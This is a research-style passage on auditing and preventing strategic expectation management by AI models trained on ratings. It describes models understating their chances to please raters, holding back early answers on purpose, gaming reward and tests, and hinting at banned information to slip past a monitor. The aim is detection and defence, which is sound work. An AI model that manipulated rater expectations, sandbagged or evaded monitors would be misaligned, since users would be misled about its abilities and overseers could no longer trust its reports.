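Models' honest forecasts of their own performance are often inaccurate. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found that models were generally bad at predicting features of their own answers, including whether a question would be hard for them. Models asked to estimate their chances of success before starting a task usually estimate too high.

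| Model and task | Average forecast | Success rate | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, command-line tasks | 86% | 73% | +13 |
| Tmax-9B, same tasks | 77% | 55% | +22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, same tasks | 80% | 42% | +38 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | +51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, changes to large codebases | 99% | 22% | +77 |

The first three rows come from Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, and the last from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. The conjectures come from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had the model choose problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. This probably exaggerates its overconfidence, since problems it had overrated were more likely to be chosen. Its forecasts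 were still informative, as it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

Some models now underrate themselves, at least when they score finished work. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its programs, typically by more than 10 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its own. Opus 5 gave itself 86% on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This could be strict self-assessment or modesty that training rewarded, and the scores alone can't show which.

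Because overconfidence is so common, a model that has learned to inflate its forecasts may look like any other model, and one that has learned to lower them may at first seem to have improved. If training on ratings moves a model's bias from +20 points to zero, its forecasts become more accurate even though nothing rewarded accuracy, and they may keep falling past that point.

### Test 1: compare forecasts with results

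Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks. It estimates its probability of success at 60% on average but succeeds on 80%, so its bias is −20 points. The standard error is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or nearly 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model underrates itself, but this could have several causes.

The wording of the question can lower a model's estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs in a finished patch before estimating whether it worked, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell about as much for working patches as for faulty ones, so the new wording made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart.

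Bias also depends on when the model makes its estimate. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged runs by another copy of itself, its bias went from +31 points a quarter of the way through a run to −10 points at three quarters. Its confidence fell by similar amounts whether the run eventually succeeded or failed. No rater rewarded the model for any of these shifts.

The type of task can also produce a bias. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates within one subject area are often consistently too high or too low. The 200 tasks should therefore cover several areas.

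#### Why the change during training matters

Suppose an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it trained on ratings, had a bias of only −3 points on the same tasks with the same prompts. Most fixed quirks of the tasks and prompt wording affect both checkpoints, so they can't easily explain the 17-point difference. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points if the two sets of results are independent, and usually less when the tasks are the same.

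The auditor should then check whether the forecasts changed or the success rate did. If the earlier checkpoint forecast 77% and succeeded on 80%, the model has become more pessimistic without becoming less able. If it forecast 57% and succeeded on 60%, the model has become much better and its forecasts haven't risen to match.

The second pattern is a real possibility. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks, had a bias 16 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's. Most of the drop came from better work rather than more modest forecasts, since its success rate was 13 points higher and its average forecast only about 3 points lower.

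A comparison run can show whether the ratings caused a fall in forecasts. The developer trains a second copy of the earlier checkpoint on the same tasks, but bases its rewards on hidden tests instead of ratings. If its forecasts fall just as much, the ratings probably aren't responsible.

It also helps to ask the model about other systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". If a checkpoint's forecasts for both have fallen equally, it may have learned that such tasks are hard, or picked up a generally pessimistic tone. If only its forecasts for itself have fallen, there is more reason to suspect strategic expectation-setting.

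#### What the model tells users and what it bets on

Models rarely give users percentages for their chance of success, and OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, without numbers, by default. An auditor who asks for a percentage may therefore get a calibrated answer from a model whose remarks to users are biased. To test the remarks themselves, she can show them to independent readers who don't know the results and ask what chance of success each remark suggests. She can then use the average of their answers as the forecast in the calculation.

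Another check is to compare the remarks with the model's decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given its stated chances of success. This suggests that the stated chances reflected whatever guided the decisions.

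After a model tells a user that a bug "may not be fixable", an auditor could offer it such a contract for that bug. If the model regularly accepts these contracts, its warnings probably understate its chances of success. Refusals are less informative, because many of the models were risk averse and turned down contracts they expected to profit from. Wording alone can shift forecasts, so the best evidence is a gap between what the model tells users and how it bets, if that gap grows from one checkpoint to the next.

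A model that lowers every forecast by 17 points still ranks the tasks in the same order, so ranking accuracy is not a useful sign of strategy.

### Test 2: change the text and keep the work

The second test measures whether the model's own expectation-setting text raises its ratings. The auditor collects real conversations that contain such text and makes three versions of each:

- the original
- one with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the forecast
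- one with a forecast that matches the model's record on similar tasks, such as "I fix about four in five bugs like this"

The patch stays the same in all three versions. Each new rater sees one version, in the original order and with similar delays, because a forecast may need time to affect the reference point. The auditor also has to remove later references to the forecast, such as "as I warned you". If a reward model supplied the training signal, it should also score all three versions.

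The auditor can compare checkpoints because these remarks come from the model under test, unlike a standard warning added to rating data. She takes the remarks that earlier and later checkpoints made about the same bugs and attaches them to the same patches. If training has selected remarks for their effect on ratings, the later checkpoints' remarks should raise ratings more.

The result means more when combined with Test 1:

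| | Text raises ratings | Text doesn't raise ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are accurate | Raters may simply value useful information | No sign of a problem |
| Forecasts are biased | Expectation management is likely if the bias and the gain both grew during training on ratings | Probably ordinary miscalibration |

An honest forecast should also help the user decide. The auditor can ask some participants, before they see the patch, to choose between waiting for the assistant and paying a small fee to pass the bug to a colleague. Accurate forecasts should lead to better choices than the neutral sentence. If the model's original remarks raise ratings but lead people to pay for help they don't need, the remarks improve the model's score while leaving users worse off.

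### Test 3: see whether early work gets worse

If training rewards only the last answer, weak early answers can pay off. The test is to train copies of one checkpoint under different arrangements and have outside raters score their first answers. But first answers might also get worse through neglect, because nothing rewards their quality directly. Three copies separate these explanations:

1. A rater scores every answer.
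2. A rater reads the whole session but scores only the last answer.
3. A rater sees and scores only the last answer.

If first answers get worse in both the second and third copies, neglect is enough to explain the decline. If they get worse only in the second copy, or much more in the second than in the third, the model may be gaining from contrast. The session should consist of separate tasks, so that the last answer doesn't have to build on a poor first one.

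The auditor should also check whether the model can still do the early work well. She gives it the same bug as the first task in some sessions and as the last task in others. If the model fixes 80% of such bugs when they come last but only 60% when they come first, it still has the skill. If this gap doesn't appear at the earlier checkpoint or in the third copy, it is strong evidence that training taught the model to hold back when a rater was watching.

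An overconfident model would struggle to hold back by just the right amount. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a score below its true ability has to know which questions it can solve. If it overestimates itself, it will fail some questions deliberately and others unexpectedly, and end up below its target. Deliberately weak first answers could therefore be worse than the strategy requires, and so easier to detect. A model that had learned a simpler habit, such as checking its first patch less carefully, wouldn't need to predict which problems it could solve.

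### Test 4: count expectation-setting text across checkpoints

The easiest test is to give every checkpoint the same prompts and count the warnings, promises and remarks about difficulty in the replies. People or a classifier can label the replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. With about 700 replies per checkpoint, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in warnings from 10% to 15% of replies at the 5% significance level.

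The count should separate warnings that came before failures from those that came before successes. Suppose the earlier checkpoint warned in 10% of replies and failed in half of those, while the later one warns in 15% and fails in a fifth of those. Useful warnings have fallen from 5% of replies to 3%, while warnings before successes have risen from 5% to 12%. A total count would show only a modest increase. Honest warnings should become rarer as a model improves at a fixed set of tasks.

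A policy can spread text by copying its own earlier style, as with the emojis in Meta's chat characters, so the auditor also needs to compare feedback formats. If warnings increase equally under ratings and under hidden tests, something other than strategic expectation-setting is causing the increase. An increase that appears only in formats that reward warnings, and mostly in the turns that receive the reward, is harder to explain without it.

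### An experiment with a rater whose biases are known

Nobody knows exactly how strong the reference effect is in human raters. A developer can avoid that problem by training a small model against a simulated rater, a short program with the effect built in.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides a useful template for this test. The experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based game. At every step, the model stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed, and the reward depended partly on how accurate that number was. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to below 12. In a control run without the accuracy reward, confidence barely got better at predicting success. Reinforcement learning can therefore reshape a small model's forecasts. A test for strategic expectation-setting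 would replace the accuracy reward with a reward for rater satisfaction.

#### The set-up

The model fixes three separate bugs in a session. The share of hidden tests that each patch passes gives its quality q on a ten-point scale. Before the first patch, the model has to state the quality it expects to deliver. The simulated rater starts with an expectation of 5, moves it halfway to the model's forecast, and after each patch moves it halfway to the quality she has just seen. Her rating is

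R = q + k·v(q − r)

where r is her current expectation and v counts shortfalls double, as before. The number k sets the strength of the reference effect. It is 1 for the main rater and 0 for the control rater, who scores quality alone.

The developer trains separate copies of the model with three kinds of feedback. In the first, raters score the final patch, and that score is credited to the whole session. In the second, they score every patch, and the scores are added up. In the third, they choose between two final patches that follow the same earlier turns, and only those final patches receive the reward.

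The table shows what the model would gain if all its patches were otherwise worth 6 and its honest forecast were also 6.

| Feedback | Rater | Forecast 0 instead of 6 | Make the first patch one point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch only | k = 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Every patch, added up | k = 1 | +5.25 | −1.75 |
| Choice between final patches | k = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Final patch only | k = 0 | 0 | 0 |
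| Every patch, added up | k = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Choice between final patches | k = 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the hypothesis is right, forecasts should fall below actual quality only in the first two rows. First patches should get worse only in the first row, and by more than any decline from neglect in the matching control.

With these settings, forecasts will probably fall at least a little, because the rater believes whatever number the model gives. It would be more useful to learn how large k has to be before forecasts fall despite noisy ratings and a penalty for drift. The developer should therefore add noise and repeat the runs with smaller values of k. A second stage should drop the required number and let the model write freely, while another model reads the text and estimates what a rater would expect. This would test whether the model learns the strategy even when it isn't required to give a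 forecast.

#### What would count against the hypothesis

The developer should write down the main measure and the failure conditions before training. A reasonable main measure is the average of forecast quality minus actual quality, compared between the k = 1 and k = 0 copies.

- If the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of even half a point in both formats that reward low forecasts, the result counts against the claim that training finds and reinforces this behaviour.
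- If forecasts fall equally with both raters, something else in training caused the fall.
- If they fall just as much in the pairwise format, the account of credit assignment is wrong or incomplete.
- If first patches don't get worse, that counts against deliberate weak starts but not against strategic forecasts.

A null result is informative only if training could have changed the model's forecasts. To check this, an extra copy of the model should receive a direct reward for low forecasts. If its forecasts don't fall either, the training set-up is too weak to test for strategic expectation-setting.

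Each condition also needs several runs with different random seeds. Hathidara fixed the main measure in advance but used only one seed for each live training run. In tests on recorded data, two seeds of the same method gave noticeably different results. Five seeds for each of the six conditions would mean 30 runs. Hathidara's live runs each took 2,880 attempts at a task, so 30 runs of that size would take about 86,000, which is small by commercial training standards.

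### What simulated raters leave out

A simulated rater with fixed rules can't learn to ignore constant pessimism, stop using the model, or check its work more carefully, as a real user might. Adding a rater who trusts forecasts less each time they prove wrong would show whether the model keeps underpromising when the rater can learn. A rater whose scores move towards the forecast (assimilation) should lead the model to boast instead, which would check that the model is responding to the rater and not just becoming more modest.

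Even then, the experiment shows only what training does with a given rater. To apply the result to a real product, the developer has to compare the smallest k that changed the model's forecasts with the reference effect measured in its own raters. If the measured effect is far smaller, strategic forecasts are less likely, though a large commercial training run might learn from an effect too weak to change forecasts in a small experiment.

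None of the four tests shows that a model represents what its raters expect. Training can make warnings more common just because they tended to come before high rewards. Anthropic suggests treating influence as a red flag for manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or would expect the person to be upset to learn of it. A model that gives warnings only out of habit might pass that check because it has nothing to disclose, but its users would get the same biased forecasts as users of a strategic model.

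Whether the model has a fixed habit or adapts to its rater affects what it will do with a new kind of rater. After training with the contrast rater, the auditor can tell the model that the next rater already knows the bug is easy, or that the next rater prefers confident assistants. A model with a fixed habit should give the same warning in both cases. If the model drops the warning for the rater who knows the bug is easy and starts promising quick fixes to the one who prefers confidence, while its success rate and bets stay the same, it is probably using information about what each rater expects or rewards.

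## Choose protections, and know how each fails

If tests show that expectations affect the reward, a developer can change how raters work, correct their ratings afterwards, or change how training uses those ratings. None of these protections fully stops expectations from affecting the reward, so most processes need more than one. Asking raters to judge fairly is probably the weakest option, since a briefing about the contrast effect didn't noticeably help the grant interviewers.

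### Change how raters work

The easiest change is to mix answers from several models and show them to each rater in a different random order. A deliberately weak answer then mostly helps other models. The interview evidence suggests that the next answer gains a quarter to a half of what a weak answer loses. If four models share the queue equally, only a quarter of that gain goes to the model that gave the weak answer, or about 6% to 13% of its loss.

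Random order spreads the effect of position evenly but doesn't remove it from any single rating. Wang and Pananjady point out that random order isn't enough in a contest, where the judges see one order and someone has to win. The remaining effect matters less in training, which averages over thousands of sessions. But random order doesn't counter the effect of a warning inside an answer, and the turns of a conversation can't be shuffled.

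For conversations, the developer can ask a fresh rater to judge the final answer. This helps only if the rater doesn't see the earlier turns, because otherwise she still reads "This may not be fixable" before the patch. She should see only the bug report, the current code and the patch. This works for a self-contained patch, but not for an answer that depends on something the user said earlier.

New raters may also be less able to tell good work from bad. When Wang and Pananjady had 240 workers rate five circles by size, the circles' average scores were closest together at the start of the sequence. The workers may have been saving extreme scores for later circles. A project that keeps replacing its raters would keep them all at this cautious stage.

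Fixed example answers can give new raters a scale. Before the session, each rater sees a few patches of different quality with their correct scores. Wang and Pananjady note that a similar method works for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Its graders occasionally get an essay with a known score and are told if their own score is too far off. These graders work full-time on essays whose quality changes slowly, whereas a model in training may improve within weeks. Examples that once covered the whole range may soon all look poor, and the developer has to replace them without moving the scale. An excellent example shown just before a rated answer could also make that answer look worse by comparison, which is the effect the examples were meant to prevent.

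#### Hide which model wrote the answer

Raters may expect more from a famous model, so Morabito and colleagues call for blinding in user studies. Hiding the name is easy for an annotation project, but a model's style can still reveal which model it is. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could identify which model had written a text. They were about as accurate after another model had paraphrased the text or translated it into Chinese, but less accurate after it had summarized the text. Rudnicka and Juzek also found in *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) that each of six current models had its own linguistic profile.

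Rewriting every answer in a neutral style may therefore fail to hide its source, and it also changes the text that raters are supposed to judge. Hiding the model's name could still work well with human raters, who may miss patterns that a classifier trained to identify the source detects. It provides less assurance with AI judges. In either case, hiding the name removes only the expectations attached to it, not those that the model creates in its answer.

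#### Ask what raters expect

Asking raters what they expect can also show whether the other protections are working, but the question may affect their ratings. Ofir and Simonson's *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience* reports field experiments in which shoppers who stated their expectations before buying gave lower evaluations afterwards. A developer who asks every rater might therefore lower all the ratings. It is safer to ask a random tenth of raters and leave their ratings out of the training data.

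#### Wait until the result is known

Delayed ratings protect against overpromising. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. A language model played the customers during training.

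The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirements, and then everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after the result | Regret |
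|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first rating would have thought the assistants equally good. The method is also fairly cheap, because no customer has to buy anything during training. A second model can simulate the outcome without reading the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. However, Liang and colleagues say that simple simulations may miss the consequences of tasks with several stages.

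Delaying ratings doesn't protect against underpromising. A programmer who knows that her patch works can still be pleased because she had expected it to fail, and waiting a week changes this only if she forgets what she expected. Delay removes the reward for boasts that turn out to be false, which could make warnings more rewarding by comparison. A delayed measure that doesn't depend on her opinion, such as whether the patch is still in the codebase after a week, largely avoids this problem.

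### Correct the ratings afterwards

When raters learn the scale as they go, an early score and a later one can mean different things. Wang and Pananjady developed an algorithm that tries to recover the true order of the items from such scores. It assumes that a rater judges each item only against those she has already seen:

score of item t = r/(t + 1) + noise

Here r is the item's place among the first t items, counting up from the worst. The first item scores about 0.5 however good it is, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady prove that these scores (without the noise) minimise the rater's average squared error in estimating each item's final rank, if the items come in random order and she knows nothing else about them.

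Suppose she scores four patches in this way, without noise.

| Patch | True place (1 = worst) | Place among patches seen so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 |

The raw scores make the fourth patch look like the worst, although the first is worse. The algorithm goes through the scores in the order she gave them and inserts each patch at the place r that best fits its score. The fourth patch's score of 0.40 is 2/5, so the algorithm correctly puts the patch second from the bottom.

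The algorithm had mixed results with real raters. Before they started, workers had some idea of how large the circles might be, which the researchers represented as a number of items each worker had supposedly already seen. The algorithm ordered ten circles more accurately than the raw scores did when that number was 5 or 10, but at zero it overcorrected and reversed the direction of the error. In the experiment with five circles in every possible order, the raw scores did well and the algorithm overcorrected, especially when it assumed little prior knowledge.

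Wang and Pananjady recommend using the algorithm alongside the raw scores, for example to find cases that need a second look. It requires items that belong on one scale, so it suits forty patches for similar bugs better than a mixture of patches and poems. It also doesn't account for the extra influence of the previous item, which was the main effect in the interviews. And it can't detect the effect of a warning, because a score that rose after a warning looks the same as a score for better work.

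A developer who has estimated how the previous output's quality affects the next rating can correct for it. With the grant interviews' coefficient of −0.09, if the previous answer was two standard deviations better than average, the developer adds 0.18 standard deviations to the next answer's rating. This correction is right only on average, being too small for raters who react strongly and too large for those who hardly react, so some of the incentive to manage expectations remains.

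#### Score the work without the forecast

Another option is to remove expectation-setting text before anyone scores the answer. If the patch gets the same score with or without "This may not be fixable", training doesn't reward adding the warning. A person or a second model can remove the text. In a product, the user still sees the full answer, while the reward model scores a copy without the forecast.

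The removal step needs clear rules for telling forecasts, such as "this may not be fixable", from facts about the finished work that a rater needs to know, such as "this patch doesn't handle empty files". A model doing the removal may miss indirect forecasts, such as a long account of failed attempts, and training could then favour those. It also can't remove the effect of weak early work on expectations, or the relief in a user's next message.

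Removal also discards honest warnings. A model that correctly warns about a difficult bug then gets no more reward than one that says nothing, so useful warnings could gradually disappear. The developer should therefore score forecasts separately for accuracy.

### Reward accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probability. A common example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

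| Forecast | Penalty if the fix works | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Changing the forecast doesn't change the first term, and the second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability.

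*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train a model that answered questions and stated its confidence. The model earned one point for each correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on every answer, right or wrong. If it has a chance p of being right and honestly states p as its confidence, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also gains by improving its answers.

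On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On other kinds of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. Training for accurate forecasts therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, but developers can't assume that the improvement in forecasts carries over fully to new tasks.

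#### Choose the weight carefully

Putting too much weight on forecast accuracy can reward deliberate failure, because a model can forecast certain failure and then fail on purpose. Suppose the Brier penalty counts twice as much as success and the model has a 25% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt earns 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = −0.125 on average, while a deliberate failure with a forecast of zero earns zero. If the penalty counts no more than success, the model always gains by improving its chances.

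The scoring rule matters too. Damani and colleagues warn against the logarithmic score, which is also proper but has no upper limit on its penalty. With a 50% chance of success, an honest attempt would score about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so deliberate failure would again score higher.

An accuracy score also can't fully cancel the incentive to please raters. Suppose the rating rises in proportion to how far the model lowers its forecast, with a drop from 100% to zero adding a tenth of the rating scale. If the model understates its chances by d, it gains 0.1d in rating but adds d² to its expected Brier penalty. That penalty is tiny when d is small, so the model still benefits from a small understatement. Its net gain, 0.1d − d², is largest at d = 0.05, an understatement of five percentage points. The developer therefore needs to hide the forecast from whoever rates the work, as well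 as score its accuracy.

This protection requires results that someone can check, such as hidden tests. It should also apply to the words the user reads, not just to a separate confidence figure. Independent readers or a second model can translate those words into probabilities, but any bias in the translation would also bias the reward.

### Limit how far later reward reaches

If the reward for a patch never reaches earlier turns, it can't reinforce an early warning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces a training method based on this idea, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method reinforces each step only with that step's own reward, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually happens.

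One of their experiments is close to expectation management, because the model set the standard for its own later work. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on a better set of hidden tests. With the new method, it earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, so the effect may not be the same size in ordinary assistants.

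With such a method, an early warning earns reward only if the overseer approves of it. She can also approve of a clarifying question before anyone knows what it will lead to. That approval could supply the feedback that was missing when Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward and training collapsed.

The drawback is that the model can't learn useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. A model trained with their method would probably not have learned it. Similarly, a coding assistant might not learn an odd-looking diagnostic step that saves hours later. In early 2025, they thought their method was probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

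The method doesn't help when the warning and the patch are in the same reply, because they share one reward. The overseer may also be misled by the warning, for instance if it makes the model seem careful. The method also fails if approval depends on the result. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When a fixed copy of the model made the decision and approval depended on the outcome, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

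For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues object to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. Both can be right about different tasks. A delayed rating suits a single recommendation whose result the user can check. Over a long job, crediting the result to every step would again reward early warnings, so approval without hindsight is safer for the early steps.

The developer can also take a middle course and let each reward count toward a few of the steps before it. In a simple simulated world with an imperfect overseer, Farquhar and colleagues found that extending rewards somewhat further back improved performance without causing the model to tamper with its reward. When they extended rewards too far back, the model did tamper.

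### Penalise habits as they appear

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues published a method that looks for exploitation during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly. Each time, it can add one new penalty to a list. A second model checks every answer against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the answer's reward by half a point. A penalty stays on the list until the policy stops triggering it. This automates what Cursor did by hand when it changed Composer's reward.

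Near the end of training on single replies, the counselling model scored 3.84 on an outside benchmark with the penalties and 3.39 without them. When training covered several turns, the score stayed high with the penalties but rose and then fell without them.

Retraining the reward model was less effective. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons in which the better answer had none of the discovered habits and the worse one had at least one. The policy still learned to exploit the new reward model, mostly through different habits. A developer who corrects a reward model's preference for warnings should therefore expect to need further corrections.

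The method can detect a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, and checking every answer makes training more expensive. It looks for patterns in text, so it could easily miss first answers that are slightly worse than they should be. In the multi-turn version, a conversation receives the same penalty for each habit whether it appears once or in every reply, so a model that has already given one warning can repeat it without further penalty.

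It may also penalise honest warnings as well as strategic ones. The developer could reduce this risk by showing both models the results of hidden tests, so that they can penalise only warnings about bugs that the model nearly always fixes.

### Decide whose judgment should count

These methods assume that the developer knows which influence on users is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues examine this assumption in their formal model of people whose judgments change. Ordinary reinforcement learning models have one fixed reward function. Theirs has a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ the person could be in, so the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another.

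In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one turns him into a believer, but he hates it, so the system loses 100 points. Each later one earns 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gains by converting him whenever it has more than two steps. The original Bob would never have wanted this, but the converted Bob would want it to continue, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right.

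Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The definitions differ mainly in which version of the person judges each action.

| Definition | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being influenced |
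| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first views, or even push her away from them |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how she develops | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Allows influence that works in one step and makes the system less capable |
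| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push her away from that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The first four definitions, the myopic one and the privileged one can allow unwanted influence because the system may get more reward by changing the person than by serving her as she is. The constrained definition blocks all influence, good or bad. The last definition allows influence only if no version of the person objects, and in a case like Bob's, one version always objects.

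A complete ban on influence goes too far because it would rule out honest warnings. A user's beliefs are part of θ, so a system that could never change them couldn't tell her that the repair will probably take all day. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings after each answer are close to real-time reward, and a single rating at the end is close to final reward, so neither prevents the model from gaining through a false warning.

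Expectations are easier to handle than preferences, because they can be accurate or inaccurate. If a model fixes four in five bugs of a certain kind, a user should expect it to fix such bugs about 80% of the time. The developer can therefore choose a privileged judge, an imagined rater who knows the model's true record. The developer can approximate this judge by scoring the work without looking at the model's forecasts, and scoring the forecasts separately for accuracy. Choosing this judge is still a choice about values, because a nervous beginner might prefer encouragement to an exact forecast, and the developer has to decide whether the model should encourage her.

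### Two worked choices

#### A paid annotation project

Suppose paid annotators compare two patches for the same bug, about forty pairs per session, and training uses single replies. The developer should:

- give each annotator a different random order, with several models in the mix
- hide the models' names and begin with a few scored examples
- remove forecasts before the annotators see the patches
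- score the forecasts separately against hidden tests

These steps mainly require time to set up the removal and the tests. Limiting the reach of later reward would add nothing, since no later reward reaches these replies. Delayed ratings would help only if annotators learned something new by waiting, such as the results of running the code.

The main measurement should test the whole process, so the developer adds a warning to one randomly chosen patch in each pair before the removal step, then handles the pair as usual. If the protection works, patches with the added warning should win about half their comparisons. About 2,200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53%. The warnings should come from real answers, and some should be indirect, because a removal step that catches only obvious phrases would pass a test that used only those phrases.

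#### A product with thumbs up and down

A product has fewer options for collecting ratings, because users know which product they're using, the turns have a natural order, and users should see honest warnings. Most of the protection therefore has to come after the user submits a rating.

The developer should train a reward model on users' thumbs ratings instead of using the ratings directly as rewards. The reward model should score several possible replies to the same conversation, with forecasts removed, and each score should reinforce only the reply that earned it. An overseer's approval can reward useful questions and plans, and a separate score should reward accurate forecasts on tasks with checkable results. Evolving penalties are worth the extra effort if the policy keeps finding new habits. When choosing which version to release, the developer should give more weight to whether users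 keep the patches than to how many thumbs up they give.

Expectations will still influence some scores. Scoring alternative replies to the same message cancels most of the effect of satisfaction left over from earlier turns, but the reward model may have learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to prefer certain kinds of work or tone.

The main measurement is the model's average forecast minus its success rate on a fixed set of tasks. The developer compares two copies trained from the same checkpoint, one with the protections and one without. If the unprotected copy starts to underrate itself and the protected copy doesn't, the protections worked, provided that the protected copy passes at least as many hidden tests as the unprotected copy. With a success rate of about 80%, the comparison needs roughly 1,000 tasks per copy to detect a five-point difference. If neither copy's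 forecasts change, the test shows no benefit from the protections, and the product may not need them.

The share of thumbs up is a poor measure of whether the protections work, because expectation management would raise it. The share may even fall when the protections work.
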